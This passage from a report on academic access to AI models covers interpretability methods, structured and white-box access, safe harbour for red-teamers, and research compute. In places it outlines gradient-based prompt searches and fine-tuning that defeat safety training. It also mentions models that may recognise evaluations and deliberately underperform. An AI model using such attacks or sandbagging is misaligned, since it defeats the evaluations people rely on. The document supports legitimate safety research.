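They used a damaged version of the first prompt instead of a second prompt, adding random noise to the tokens that named the subject, such as "Space Needle". This usually made the model fail to give the correct answer. They then restored one activation vector at a time to its value from the undamaged prompt. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7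 points, nearly half of the loss. Near that layer and token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers act as a memory, from which the model retrieves facts at the end of the subject's name. To test this, they added a rank-1 update to one MLP matrix, as a rank-1 adapter does. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the prompt.

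Hase and colleagues challenged the conclusion a year later, mainly using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. If the tracing method finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers it identifies. They found almost no relation between tracing results and editing success, and edits often worked better in other layers. Separately, Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise and swapping in a second prompt can point to different parts of a model. They preferred swapping because noise creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

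Restoring that vector still brings back much of the answer, so the information passes through it. The claim that the fact is stored there is weaker, because a successful edit may override the answer at another point between input and output. Both challenges came within about two years, partly because anyone could download the models and rerun the experiments on modest hardware.

### Sparse autoencoders

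Probes and patching can only test for concepts that somebody has already thought of, but researchers would also like to list the other concepts a model uses. Reading individual neurons (single numbers inside a layer) seldom works, because many respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that the model represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so the directions for those concepts overlap.

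A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing by describing each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used at Google DeepMind, the first step turns the vector x into a list f of dictionary weights, and the second rebuilds the vector from that list:

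f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The function σ sets a weight to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each direction. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero weights in f).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using many directions. Suppose the SAE can rebuild a vector from 50 directions with an error of 0.20, or from 80 directions with an error of 0.12. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.70 and 0.92, so training favors the shorter description. If λ is 0.001, they are 0.25 and 0.20, so it favors the more accurate one. Nobody knows the right λ, so researchers usually train several dictionaries for the same place in the model.

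After training, a person or another language model names each direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows one direction that responds to phrases typical of online scams. Researchers can also add directions to the model's activations to see what changes. In another of the company's examples, this made a model talk like a pirate.

SAEs cost much more than the other two techniques. For a dictionary of 131,072 directions, Lieberum and colleagues could process 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, which together are slightly slower at peak than four A100s. Training on 8 billion tokens therefore takes

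8 billion ÷ 4,096 × 0.045 s ≈ 88,000 seconds, or about a day.

A typical academic could afford to train the dictionary, but the training data are a bigger obstacle. Running a 9-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about three times as many operations as training the dictionary, though stopping the run at the layer of interest reduces this. Storing the activation vectors from one place in the model takes about 100 tebibytes. A group without that much space can generate the vectors as it needs them, but must then rerun the model for every new dictionary.

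### Dictionaries that companies release

Each dictionary covers one place in one model, so researchers need dictionaries throughout the model to follow a computation from layer to layer. Few universities could train that many. Gemma Scope supplies them for every layer of two open-weight Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for a few layers of the 27B version. It includes more than 2,000 dictionaries, some of which differ only in sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the compute needed to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so four A100s would need more than a year and a half to do 20% of that, even at theoretical peak speed.

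| Work | Example | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Three probes, 371 examples, 27-billion-parameter model | About 2 minutes on two H100s |
| Activation patching | 480 states, 32 examples, Llama-3.1-8B | Under 3 minutes on a machine with four H100s |
| One SAE | 131,072 directions, 8 billion tokens | About a day on eight TPU v3 chips, plus running the model |
| A full set of SAEs | Gemma Scope | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute |

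Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat-tuned versions. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. In May 2026, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) added sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for all layers of seven Qwen models. A student can download an SAE from one of these sets and begin work the same day.

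This saves universities an expense they could not afford, but the companies choose which models to cover and how long to continue. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team says it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although it hopes others will find the tools useful. A third Gemma Scope is not guaranteed. The largest model in any of the three sets has 35 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have several hundred billion or more.

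### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Those larger models pose a hardware problem even when a technique needs little compute. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which exceeds the combined memory of ten A100s, and a group that finds enough GPUs still has to divide the model among machines. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, describe graduate students who spend their time repairing machines and updating software, work that researchers in industry do not have to do.

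The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University keeps large open-weight models running on shared GPUs and lets outside researchers read and change their activations. David Bau, one of the researchers behind the GPT-2 study, leads the project. It received $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

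Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the usual software for neural networks. They first download an outline of the model without its parameters, and the download site checks whether the model's owner has given them permission. As they write code for steps such as replacing the output of layer 16, NNsight records the steps without running them. The record is a graph, which lists the operations and the connections between them.

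NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF's front-end server, which passes it to the first of the GPUs that hold the requested model. That GPU forwards the whole graph to the others, each of which stores a slice of the parameters. Together they run the model and insert the researcher's operations at the right points. The first GPU collects the values the researcher asked to save, NDIF notifies the researcher's computer, and NNsight downloads the results. The researcher's computer never holds the model and may not need a GPU.

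Many people can share one copy of a model on NDIF because each request changes only its own run and leaves the stored parameters alone. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, needs a separate copy for each user. NDIF also avoids moving large activation vectors back and forth. Petals, an earlier system that spread models over volunteers' computers, had to send these vectors to the user for every change and was much slower at activation patching. Each request to NDIF adds a roughly constant delay, but in the team's tests the service was faster than a group's own machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

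In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) as "warm". "Hot" probably means that a model is already in GPU memory, and "warm" that NDIF loads it on request. The hardware was 32 GPUs, with eight H200s in one machine and 24 A40s split evenly across six others. The H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, enough for either Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-R1 but not both at once. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and an image generator.

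After a pilot in autumn 2025, NDIF, which had limited users to a fixed list of models, began to load other open models on demand. These include checkpoints, or copies saved partway through training, which a safety researcher could use to look for when a failure first appears. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded hardware to people who have an American affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can run NNsight on their own machines.

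NDIF cannot provide access to the internals of closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that companies could offer the same kind of white-box access to these models without releasing the parameters.

### Small and old models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined the models used in 184 interpretability papers. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest open-weight model studied scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing would score 25%. Much better open models were available, so the researchers attribute at least part of the gap to hardware and engineering constraints.

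Researchers probably also choose small models out of habit and for good scientific reasons. A small model is easier to understand completely, and a group that uses GPT-2 can compare its results with years of earlier work. But a model that can barely answer exam questions has little capacity to plan a deception or hide its reasoning. Findings about how it recalls facts may extend to larger models, but it may lack the mechanisms behind more advanced failures. The survey predates widespread use of NDIF and Gemma Scope 2, which make larger models easier to study.

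### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

SAEs attracted much of the field's attention in 2024, but several results since then have been disappointing. In March 2025, the DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE-based probes. The result was one of the team's reasons for giving SAE research less priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested SAEs on probing tasks where a dictionary of ready-made concepts should help, such as those with very few examples or wrong labels. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values shared only about 30% of their directions. If those directions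 were the model's own concepts, the two sets should have overlapped much more.

Dictionary quality is also hard to measure. In a common method, a language model describes each direction, and the description is scored on how well it predicts when the direction is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores fail to separate a trained model from one with random parameters. A random model has learned nothing, so a good score may largely reflect patterns in the text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines, a check that takes little compute and that any university group can add to its own experiments.

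Researchers even disagree about the problem that SAEs were meant to solve. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire claimed that individual neurons are much easier to read than researchers had thought. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B found that nearly 90% of "neuron poles", which seem to be the positive and negative sides of each neuron's response, each had one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that some of his examples still look mixed. The technical paper had not yet appeared.

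These results are mainly evidence against using SAEs to detect something for which labelled examples exist, because a linear probe does that better and takes almost no compute. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to look for unexpected concepts, because there are no labelled examples to train a probe on. A group that finds something this way should confirm it with patching or another intervention before drawing conclusions about the model.

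### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

Only developers can obtain some findings. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, and found directions related to deception and to security flaws in code. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported further findings that a developer could obtain only from its own frontier models. Outsiders can try the methods on open models, but they cannot repeat the original experiments or check whether another explanation fits the data better. Developers can also compare a model before and after each stage of safety training, which outsiders can do only when a company releases the intermediate versions.

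One reason to study open-weight models is that a mechanism found in one may well exist in closed models too. As far as is publicly known, both kinds are built from similar layers and go through similar stages of training. Open-weight models are also worth studying in their own right, because people use them widely and a developer cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

Open-weight models have also not been far behind the best models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate is a year old, and benchmark scores may overstate open models' abilities if their developers pay more attention to popular tests. If the estimate is still roughly right, academics can download a model about as capable as the best models from three months earlier.

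In practice, the models that academics can study in detail are considerably older. Gemma 3, which was never among the most capable open models, came out in March 2025, and its dictionaries followed nine months later. The largest Llama model on NDIF dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so in June 2026 they were about 23 and 17 months old. This delay does little harm to research on mechanisms that many models share, such as how they recall facts, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a failure that first appeared in models released in 2026.

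## Access to companies' models and data

A university group that wants to explain a failure in a closed model needs the developer's cooperation. Developers can offer anything from a chat window to a copy of the model's parameters, and the level of access they choose determines which experiments the group can run.

### Levels of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and learning about its data and training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses broader terms from software testing. With black-box access, an outsider sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access lets them see and change everything, and grey-box access covers the range in between. "Outside-the-box"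 access means access to documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. The table draws on both classifications.

| Access | A safety experiment it allows | Why the previous level is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Talking the model into answering a harmful request | |
| API | Running hundreds of prompt-injection tests and counting the failures | Someone has to type every chat message |
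| Token probabilities | Measuring how likely a very rare harmful answer is | The answer may never appear in an affordable number of samples |
| Fine-tuning | Checking whether a few harmful examples undo the safety training | The user cannot change the model |
| Internal activations | Checking whether the model registers a user's political views | Outputs may not reveal what the model has registered |
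| Full weights | Using gradients to search for prompts that defeat the safety training | Activations do not show which change to a prompt would help |
| Training and usage data | Finding out whether a model copied a failure from its training data, or how often real users encounter it | The weights contain neither record |

Token probabilities help because a language model picks each token at random from a list of probabilities, so the probability of a phrase is the product of those of its tokens. If a harmful answer opens with five tokens that each have a probability of 0.1, the opening has a probability of

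0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000.

A researcher who can see the probability a model assigns to a chosen text gets this figure from a single query. One who can only sample answers needs about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the opening at least once, which costs $1,200 at 200 tokens per answer and $20 per million tokens. But the probability covers only one wording, and a model can express the same harmful content in many ways.

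Casper and colleagues give the example of a researcher who suspects that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Testing outputs may or may not turn up examples. With access to activations, the researcher can train a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics than finding no examples in its outputs. But the strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the probe, as the Othello studies showed.

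With access to a model's full weights, software can estimate how much replacing each token in a prompt would raise the probability of a harmful answer. It then tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person is unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues point out that attacks developed on open-weight models have also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Universities can therefore use open-weight models as a partial substitute for white-box access to closed ones.

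Companies do not always grant these levels of access in order. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without showing them its activations, and many open-weight models come without their training data.

### The limits of black-box access

A language model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could test. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can therefore reveal failures but can't prove there are none. With black-box access, an outsider also can't tell whether a chatbot's refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The difference matters if the company later changes the filter, or if someone steals the model without it. Harmful abilities can also remain hidden after safety training, and fine-tuning on a small number of examples can bring them back.

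Bucknall and Trager studied how access affects the choice of research projects. They collected 66 safety papers, starting with those that five AI organisations had published since 2020 and adding papers that cited them. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 used only models that the firm had built. Academics wrote 18 papers, of which ten used only open models and five used only an API. None of the 19 papers on alignment relied on an API, because such work usually requires fine-tuning. The sample overrepresents companies because the search began with their papers, but the two groups worked very differently.

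They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access often decided whether a project went ahead. One chose other projects to avoid the limitations, and another could not study how models respond to fine-tuning because there was no practical way to fine-tune them. These interviews date from 2023, when the best open models were much further behind closed ones. A similar group could now do more with a downloaded model, but it still could not study a failure that occurs only in a closed one.

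*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access in addition to ordinary testing and concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

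The case for deeper access is strongest for fine-tuning and automated attacks, which have already exposed failures that ordinary questions miss. It is weaker for interpretability. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident that no interpretability method was ready to support claims about safety, and later disappointing results with sparse autoencoders suggest this caution was reasonable. Several of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for companies and would benefit from better access.

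### Security and secrecy

Developers' main objection is that deeper access could leak a model or the methods used to build it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite work that used token probabilities, a limited form of access, to infer details of a model's architecture. An evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could also misuse it, for example to plan a cyberattack. Bucknall and Trager add that revealing a model's size could give competitors a target, and that others can train a cheaper imitation on a model's outputs.

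Most proposals for preventing leaks keep the model on the company's servers. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, outsiders submit code that can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. NDIF already offers similar access to open models. In another version, researchers develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, and the company runs the finished code on the real model. For work that needs unrestricted access, evaluators could go to a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts can add confidentiality rules and penalties. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may leak more know-how than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire from one another.

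These safeguards are still incomplete. Designing an interface that is flexible enough for research but doesn't let anyone reconstruct the model is an open problem, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of harmless-looking outputs could reveal parameters. Charnock and colleagues note that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient for large computations. Safeguards also take up company staff time.

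Confidentiality is a particular problem for academics. Bucknall and Trager propose giving sensitive details only to trusted researchers who agree not to share them, and they accept that this could limit what those researchers publish. That limit matters more to a doctoral student, who needs papers, than to an evaluation company, which can deliver a private report to its client. They also suggest that an independent board could decide who gets access, but this would help universities only if the board settled publication terms in advance.

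*Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. Its framework covers independent researchers as well as evaluation companies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Anthropic has given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before the model went on sale, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Its current programme is much larger and much less personal. It offers free API credits for safety research, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). OpenAI runs a similar scheme.

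| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, more in rare cases |
| Eligibility | Researchers at universities or other research organisations, and non-profits that do research | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority |
| Models | Publicly available models | Standard public models |
| Decisions | Every three months | Every month |
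| Permitted work | Research on safety and social effects, within the usage policies | Safety and alignment research, within the usage policy |
| Publication | Refers applicants to a sharing and publication policy | States no conditions |
| Number of recipients | Not stated | Not stated |

University researchers are eligible for both if they live in a country where the company offers its API. OpenAI says it is especially interested in people with limited funds. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, recipients who change universities cannot take their credits with them, and anyone who needs more credits has to apply again.

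At $20 per million output tokens, $1,000 buys 50 million tokens, or 250 runs of an agent that writes 200,000 tokens per task. This is enough for a pilot study or a student project, but not for a comparison as large as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

The credits mostly discount access that anyone can buy. Neither scheme includes unreleased models. Anthropic reserves its own for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships" and offers fine-tuning only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service. The company says it receives thousands of applications a month, does not reply to unsuccessful applicants and gives no reasons for rejecting them.

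Google and Meta support outside research partly through open-weight models, which researchers can use without applying for credits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., March 2024) recorded a researcher access programme at Meta but none at Google. Either company may have changed its arrangements since.

OpenAI also has a newer scheme, easily confused with its credits. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reports that it offers 100,000 people free access to ChatGPT, along with training and support for scientific work. The scheme helps academics use ChatGPT in their research, but safety researchers need to study the model itself.

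### Account suspensions and the safe harbour

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. An automated monitor can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks for bomb-making instructions from any other user who does. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many common safety tests. They reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

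In the best-documented case, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted images, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues keep most other cases anonymous, and they rely on informal discussions among people who chose to do this research. Their evidence therefore shows that suspensions happen but not how often, and it leaves out people who avoided the work for fear of losing an account they needed for other projects.

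They propose that companies make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws, which usually include keeping the details confidential for about 90 days. In the United States, companies could otherwise sue under laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protections. The company could not decide alone what counts as good faith. The promise would cover civil lawsuits but not criminal charges, so governments would have to clarify, for example, how researchers may test for illegal images.

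The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance. Each university would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social-media data. A company that did not want to delegate approval could instead offer an independently reviewed appeals process.

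Criminals could pose as researchers. The legal commitment handles this fairly well because it protects only people who followed the rules, which a court can check afterwards. Protecting accounts is harder because the company has to distinguish researchers from criminals during testing. Approval by universities would help, but some might refuse to take responsibility for what their students do with a model.

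OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues considered its scope unclear. There has been less progress on protecting researchers' accounts. In 2026, participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit schemes still had to follow the normal usage policies. OpenAI directs researchers who think it has banned them by mistake to its help centre. Anthropic advises research programmes to share a single account and enforces its policy when an organisation's prompts exceed certain violation rates, so one student's jailbreaking experiments could put a whole group's access at risk.

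Anthropic offers two alternatives. People who study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, and researchers who work closely with Anthropic employees can ask them to request an exemption. The second route makes permission depend partly on personal contacts, the kind of favouritism Longpre and colleagues wanted independent review to prevent.

### Results that outsiders cannot repeat or explain

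A developer can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. Suppose one group finds that an attack works in 48% of tests, and another group later gets 30%. If the original model is no longer available, nobody can tell whether the first result was wrong or the company changed the model. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommend keeping old versions available to researchers. Anthropic does this for certain retired models in special cases, through a separate application and at the normal price. Open-weight models avoid the problem because a group can keep its own copy.

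Researchers may also lack basic facts about a model that is still available. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to its training with human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that the model had never had such training. The observations were unaffected, but the explanation no longer made sense.

Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. Many recent models work through a problem in intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and outsiders often can't see all of it. If a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the skill, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to the chain of thought helps evaluators tell these cases apart and spot dangerous reasoning. It is still imperfect evidence because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models' explanations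 of their decisions often don't match how the models reached those decisions.

Depending on the company under study can also affect which questions researchers ask. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have an incentive to choose milder tests because they don't know how companies will react to more alarming ones. A company that selects applicants by its own research priorities will probably fund little work on problems it has overlooked, which can narrow the field even if the company suppresses no results.

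### Restricted releases and outside evaluators

In 2026, some developers began to restrict their strongest models or capabilities to selected users. *Axios* reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so a university that ran Cybench on it would partly be measuring refusals. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first, according to *Business Today*. It is unclear whether either company has included university researchers among the selected users.

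Some restricted offers include academics. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program gives free access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to researchers, public health teams and other organisations working on defences against biological threats. The program may help a laboratory that develops vaccines, but it does not obviously cover one that wants to study how dangerous the model is.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would make such restrictions systematic. It proposes broad access to deliberately limited models for education, registered access to stronger models, still below the frontier, for research, and frontier access only for vetted organisations and purposes. This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but a university that did not pass the vetting could not study failures that appear only in the most capable models.

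Restrictions also affect groups that use AI agents as research labour. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* argues that a growing gap between insiders' and outsiders' access would prevent outside safety researchers from using the best models to do research. Kirgis and colleagues had this problem when they could not test agents running on Claude Fable 5.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. It is unclear whether university researchers will be eligible. The arrangement would suit organisations with full-time evaluators better than academics who teach, and academics who took part would need the right to publish what they find.

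European rules create another route to access. Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the final version kept a requirement for independent external evaluation that negotiators had considered removing. According to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show either that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies or that it could not find a suitably qualified evaluator.

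The Code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step change. They believe these levels match the Code's three standards, which are best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes.

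A qualified university team could presumably serve as an evaluator, but the developer chooses whom to appoint. Short deadlines are another obstacle. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and few academic groups could put aside their other work for such a test. The requirement concerns evaluations of particular models, so it gives academics no general right to use a model for their own research. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asks for future versions of the code to include robust safe-harbour provisions for evaluators.

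### Data on how people use AI

Even complete access to a model's parameters would not show what happens when people use the model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that many risks depend on the product around the model, including its filters, the tools it can use and the prompts people write. A customer that builds a service on a developer's API may leave out safeguards that the developer includes in its own chatbot. Other harms develop slowly. For example, researchers can't tell from a single test conversation whether an assistant makes people emotionally dependent over several months.

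Companies record much of what researchers would need for such studies, including conversations, errors and safety incidents. Outsiders have to rely on press reports, incident databases and old or heavily aggregated collections of chats. Companies publish some analyses, and Anthropic, for instance, has a privacy-preserving tool called Clio for studying conversations. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covers users of the company's app but leaves out businesses that use the API. They also argue that companies have little reason to investigate harms publicly when the results could hurt sales or be used against them in court.

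Their proposal resembles the way regulators handle data on financial trades. For high-risk uses, companies would provide a secure interface with three kinds of data: logs of events, records of how the system processed each request, and details of the model version and its training. Verified academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that share data and researchers who use it would both have legal protection.

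Strauss and colleagues say the technology already exists and that companies could adapt it with minimal effort. That is probably too optimistic, because logs stored in a common format can still reveal what people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. The proposal would protect users with differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether any one person is in the data. In a standard method for counting users, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, that is about 14 users, which would hardly matter if 10,000 people showed signs of dependence on a chatbot but would hide a dangerous failure that affected five.

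Limited samples have the same weakness. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Academics could use such samples to study common problems, such as flattery or bad medical advice, and to check companies' claims about them. To study rare failures, they would need companies to search the full logs for them, or they would need the deeper access that the proposal gives auditors.

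## National research clouds and shared clusters

Researchers who get access to a model's parameters or a company's logs still need GPUs to analyse them. If their university has too few, they can apply to a research cloud, which is computing that a government funds or coordinates and allocates to researchers. Research clouds are much larger than a department's cluster and are usually free for academics. But they serve every field that uses AI, so safety researchers compete with biologists, climate scientists and engineers for the same machines.

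### From application to results

ACCESS, a US programme funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), allocates time on supercomputers around the country. Applicants who are approved receive credits, which they exchange for hours on a machine at a rate that depends on the hardware. The table combines the limits in ACCESS's *Project Types* with the requirements in the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*.

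| Project type | Credits | What the applicant writes | When to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Up to 400,000 | One paragraph and a CV | Any time |
| Discover | Up to 1.5 million | One page | Any time |
| Accelerate | Up to 3 million | Three pages, for a review panel | Any time |
| Maximize | More than 3 million | Ten pages, for a review panel | Twice a year |

For the two smaller types, the centres that own the machines only check that the project suits them. Most requests get approval in under 24 hours, according to a presentation from NJEdge (2026), a technology consortium of New Jersey colleges.

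An approved group still has to queue for GPUs. The group logs in remotely, installs its software, copies over its models and data, and writes a script that states how many GPUs each job needs and for how long. A scheduling program starts each job when enough GPUs are free. A job for one GPU may start within minutes, while one that needs several linked machines may wait for days. Clusters also tend to limit how long a job can run, so a long training run has to save its progress and rejoin the queue.

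An award of 10,000 GPU-hours would keep four GPUs busy for

10,000 ÷ (4 × 24) ≈ 104 days.

An allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours is worth about $18,600 at the $1.86 per GPU-hour that Khandelwal and colleagues' figures imply for reserved cloud machines. On A100s, it would be enough for two to five complete training runs of Pythia-1B, depending on how well the group optimises them, but not for one of Pythia-6.9B, which takes about 16,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning needs much less. The automated searches that Chen and colleagues ran each used about 75 GPU-hours of training, so the same allocation would be enough for more than 130 of them on similar GPUs.

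Groups with larger needs can get more. ACCESS (2024) reports that 90 Maximize projects received more than 4 million GPU-hours in the round that closed in September 2024, along with nearly 1.6 billion hours on ordinary processors. The GPU time averages about 44,000 hours per project, or five GPUs for a year, and the projects that used GPUs heavily must have received more. The average project got 90% of what it asked for, but the GPU total is small compared with OpenAI's fleet, which uses 4 million GPU-hours in less than two and a half hours.

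Many academics make do with a few GPUs of their own even though these awards are easy to get. Gil and Jha give several reasons in their report on a 2024 workshop of AI and computing specialists. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, and a shared queue can hold up their experiments in the last weeks before a deadline. Applicants for large allocations have to describe what they will do and what they expect to find, which is difficult in exploratory work, where a failed experiment may change the whole plan. Learning to move work from a local machine to a national one also takes considerable time, and many AI researchers don't know what is available. Some groups that pool their own hardware give priority to whoever has the next deadline, and Gil and Jha think national facilities would need to offer similar guarantees to attract AI researchers.

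Experienced universities therefore make the most use of national machines. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. ACCESS may change soon because its current NSF award ends in 2027.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's attempt to build a similar system specifically for AI. A federal task force recommended it in January 2023, and President Biden ordered a pilot that October. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024 with 12 other federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners. The pilot combines time on existing public supercomputers with contributions from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so applicants can get credits for commercial models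 as well as GPU-hours (Bates, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*).

From May 2024, researchers based in the United States could apply to the NAIRR pilot at any time. Those who applied by the 15th of a month got a decision by the end of it, and awards lasted 12 months, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The pilot had made more than 150 awards by late 2024. In September 2026, NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. Allen and Taufer give a figure of about 900, which includes educators who use the pilot for teaching.

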